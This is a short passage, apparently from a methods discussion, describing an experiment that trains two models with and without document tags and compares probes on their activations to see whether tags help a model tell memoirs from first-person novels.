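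To find out whether tags also teach the category, a developer could train two models on the same documents, one with tags on half of them and one with none. The developer could then fit the same type of probe to each model's activations for untagged memoirs and first-person novels, and test it on authors and publishers absent from the probe's training data. A higher score for the first model would suggest that the tags had made the distinction clearer. Equal scores would suggest that the model could learn it just as well from the text alone.
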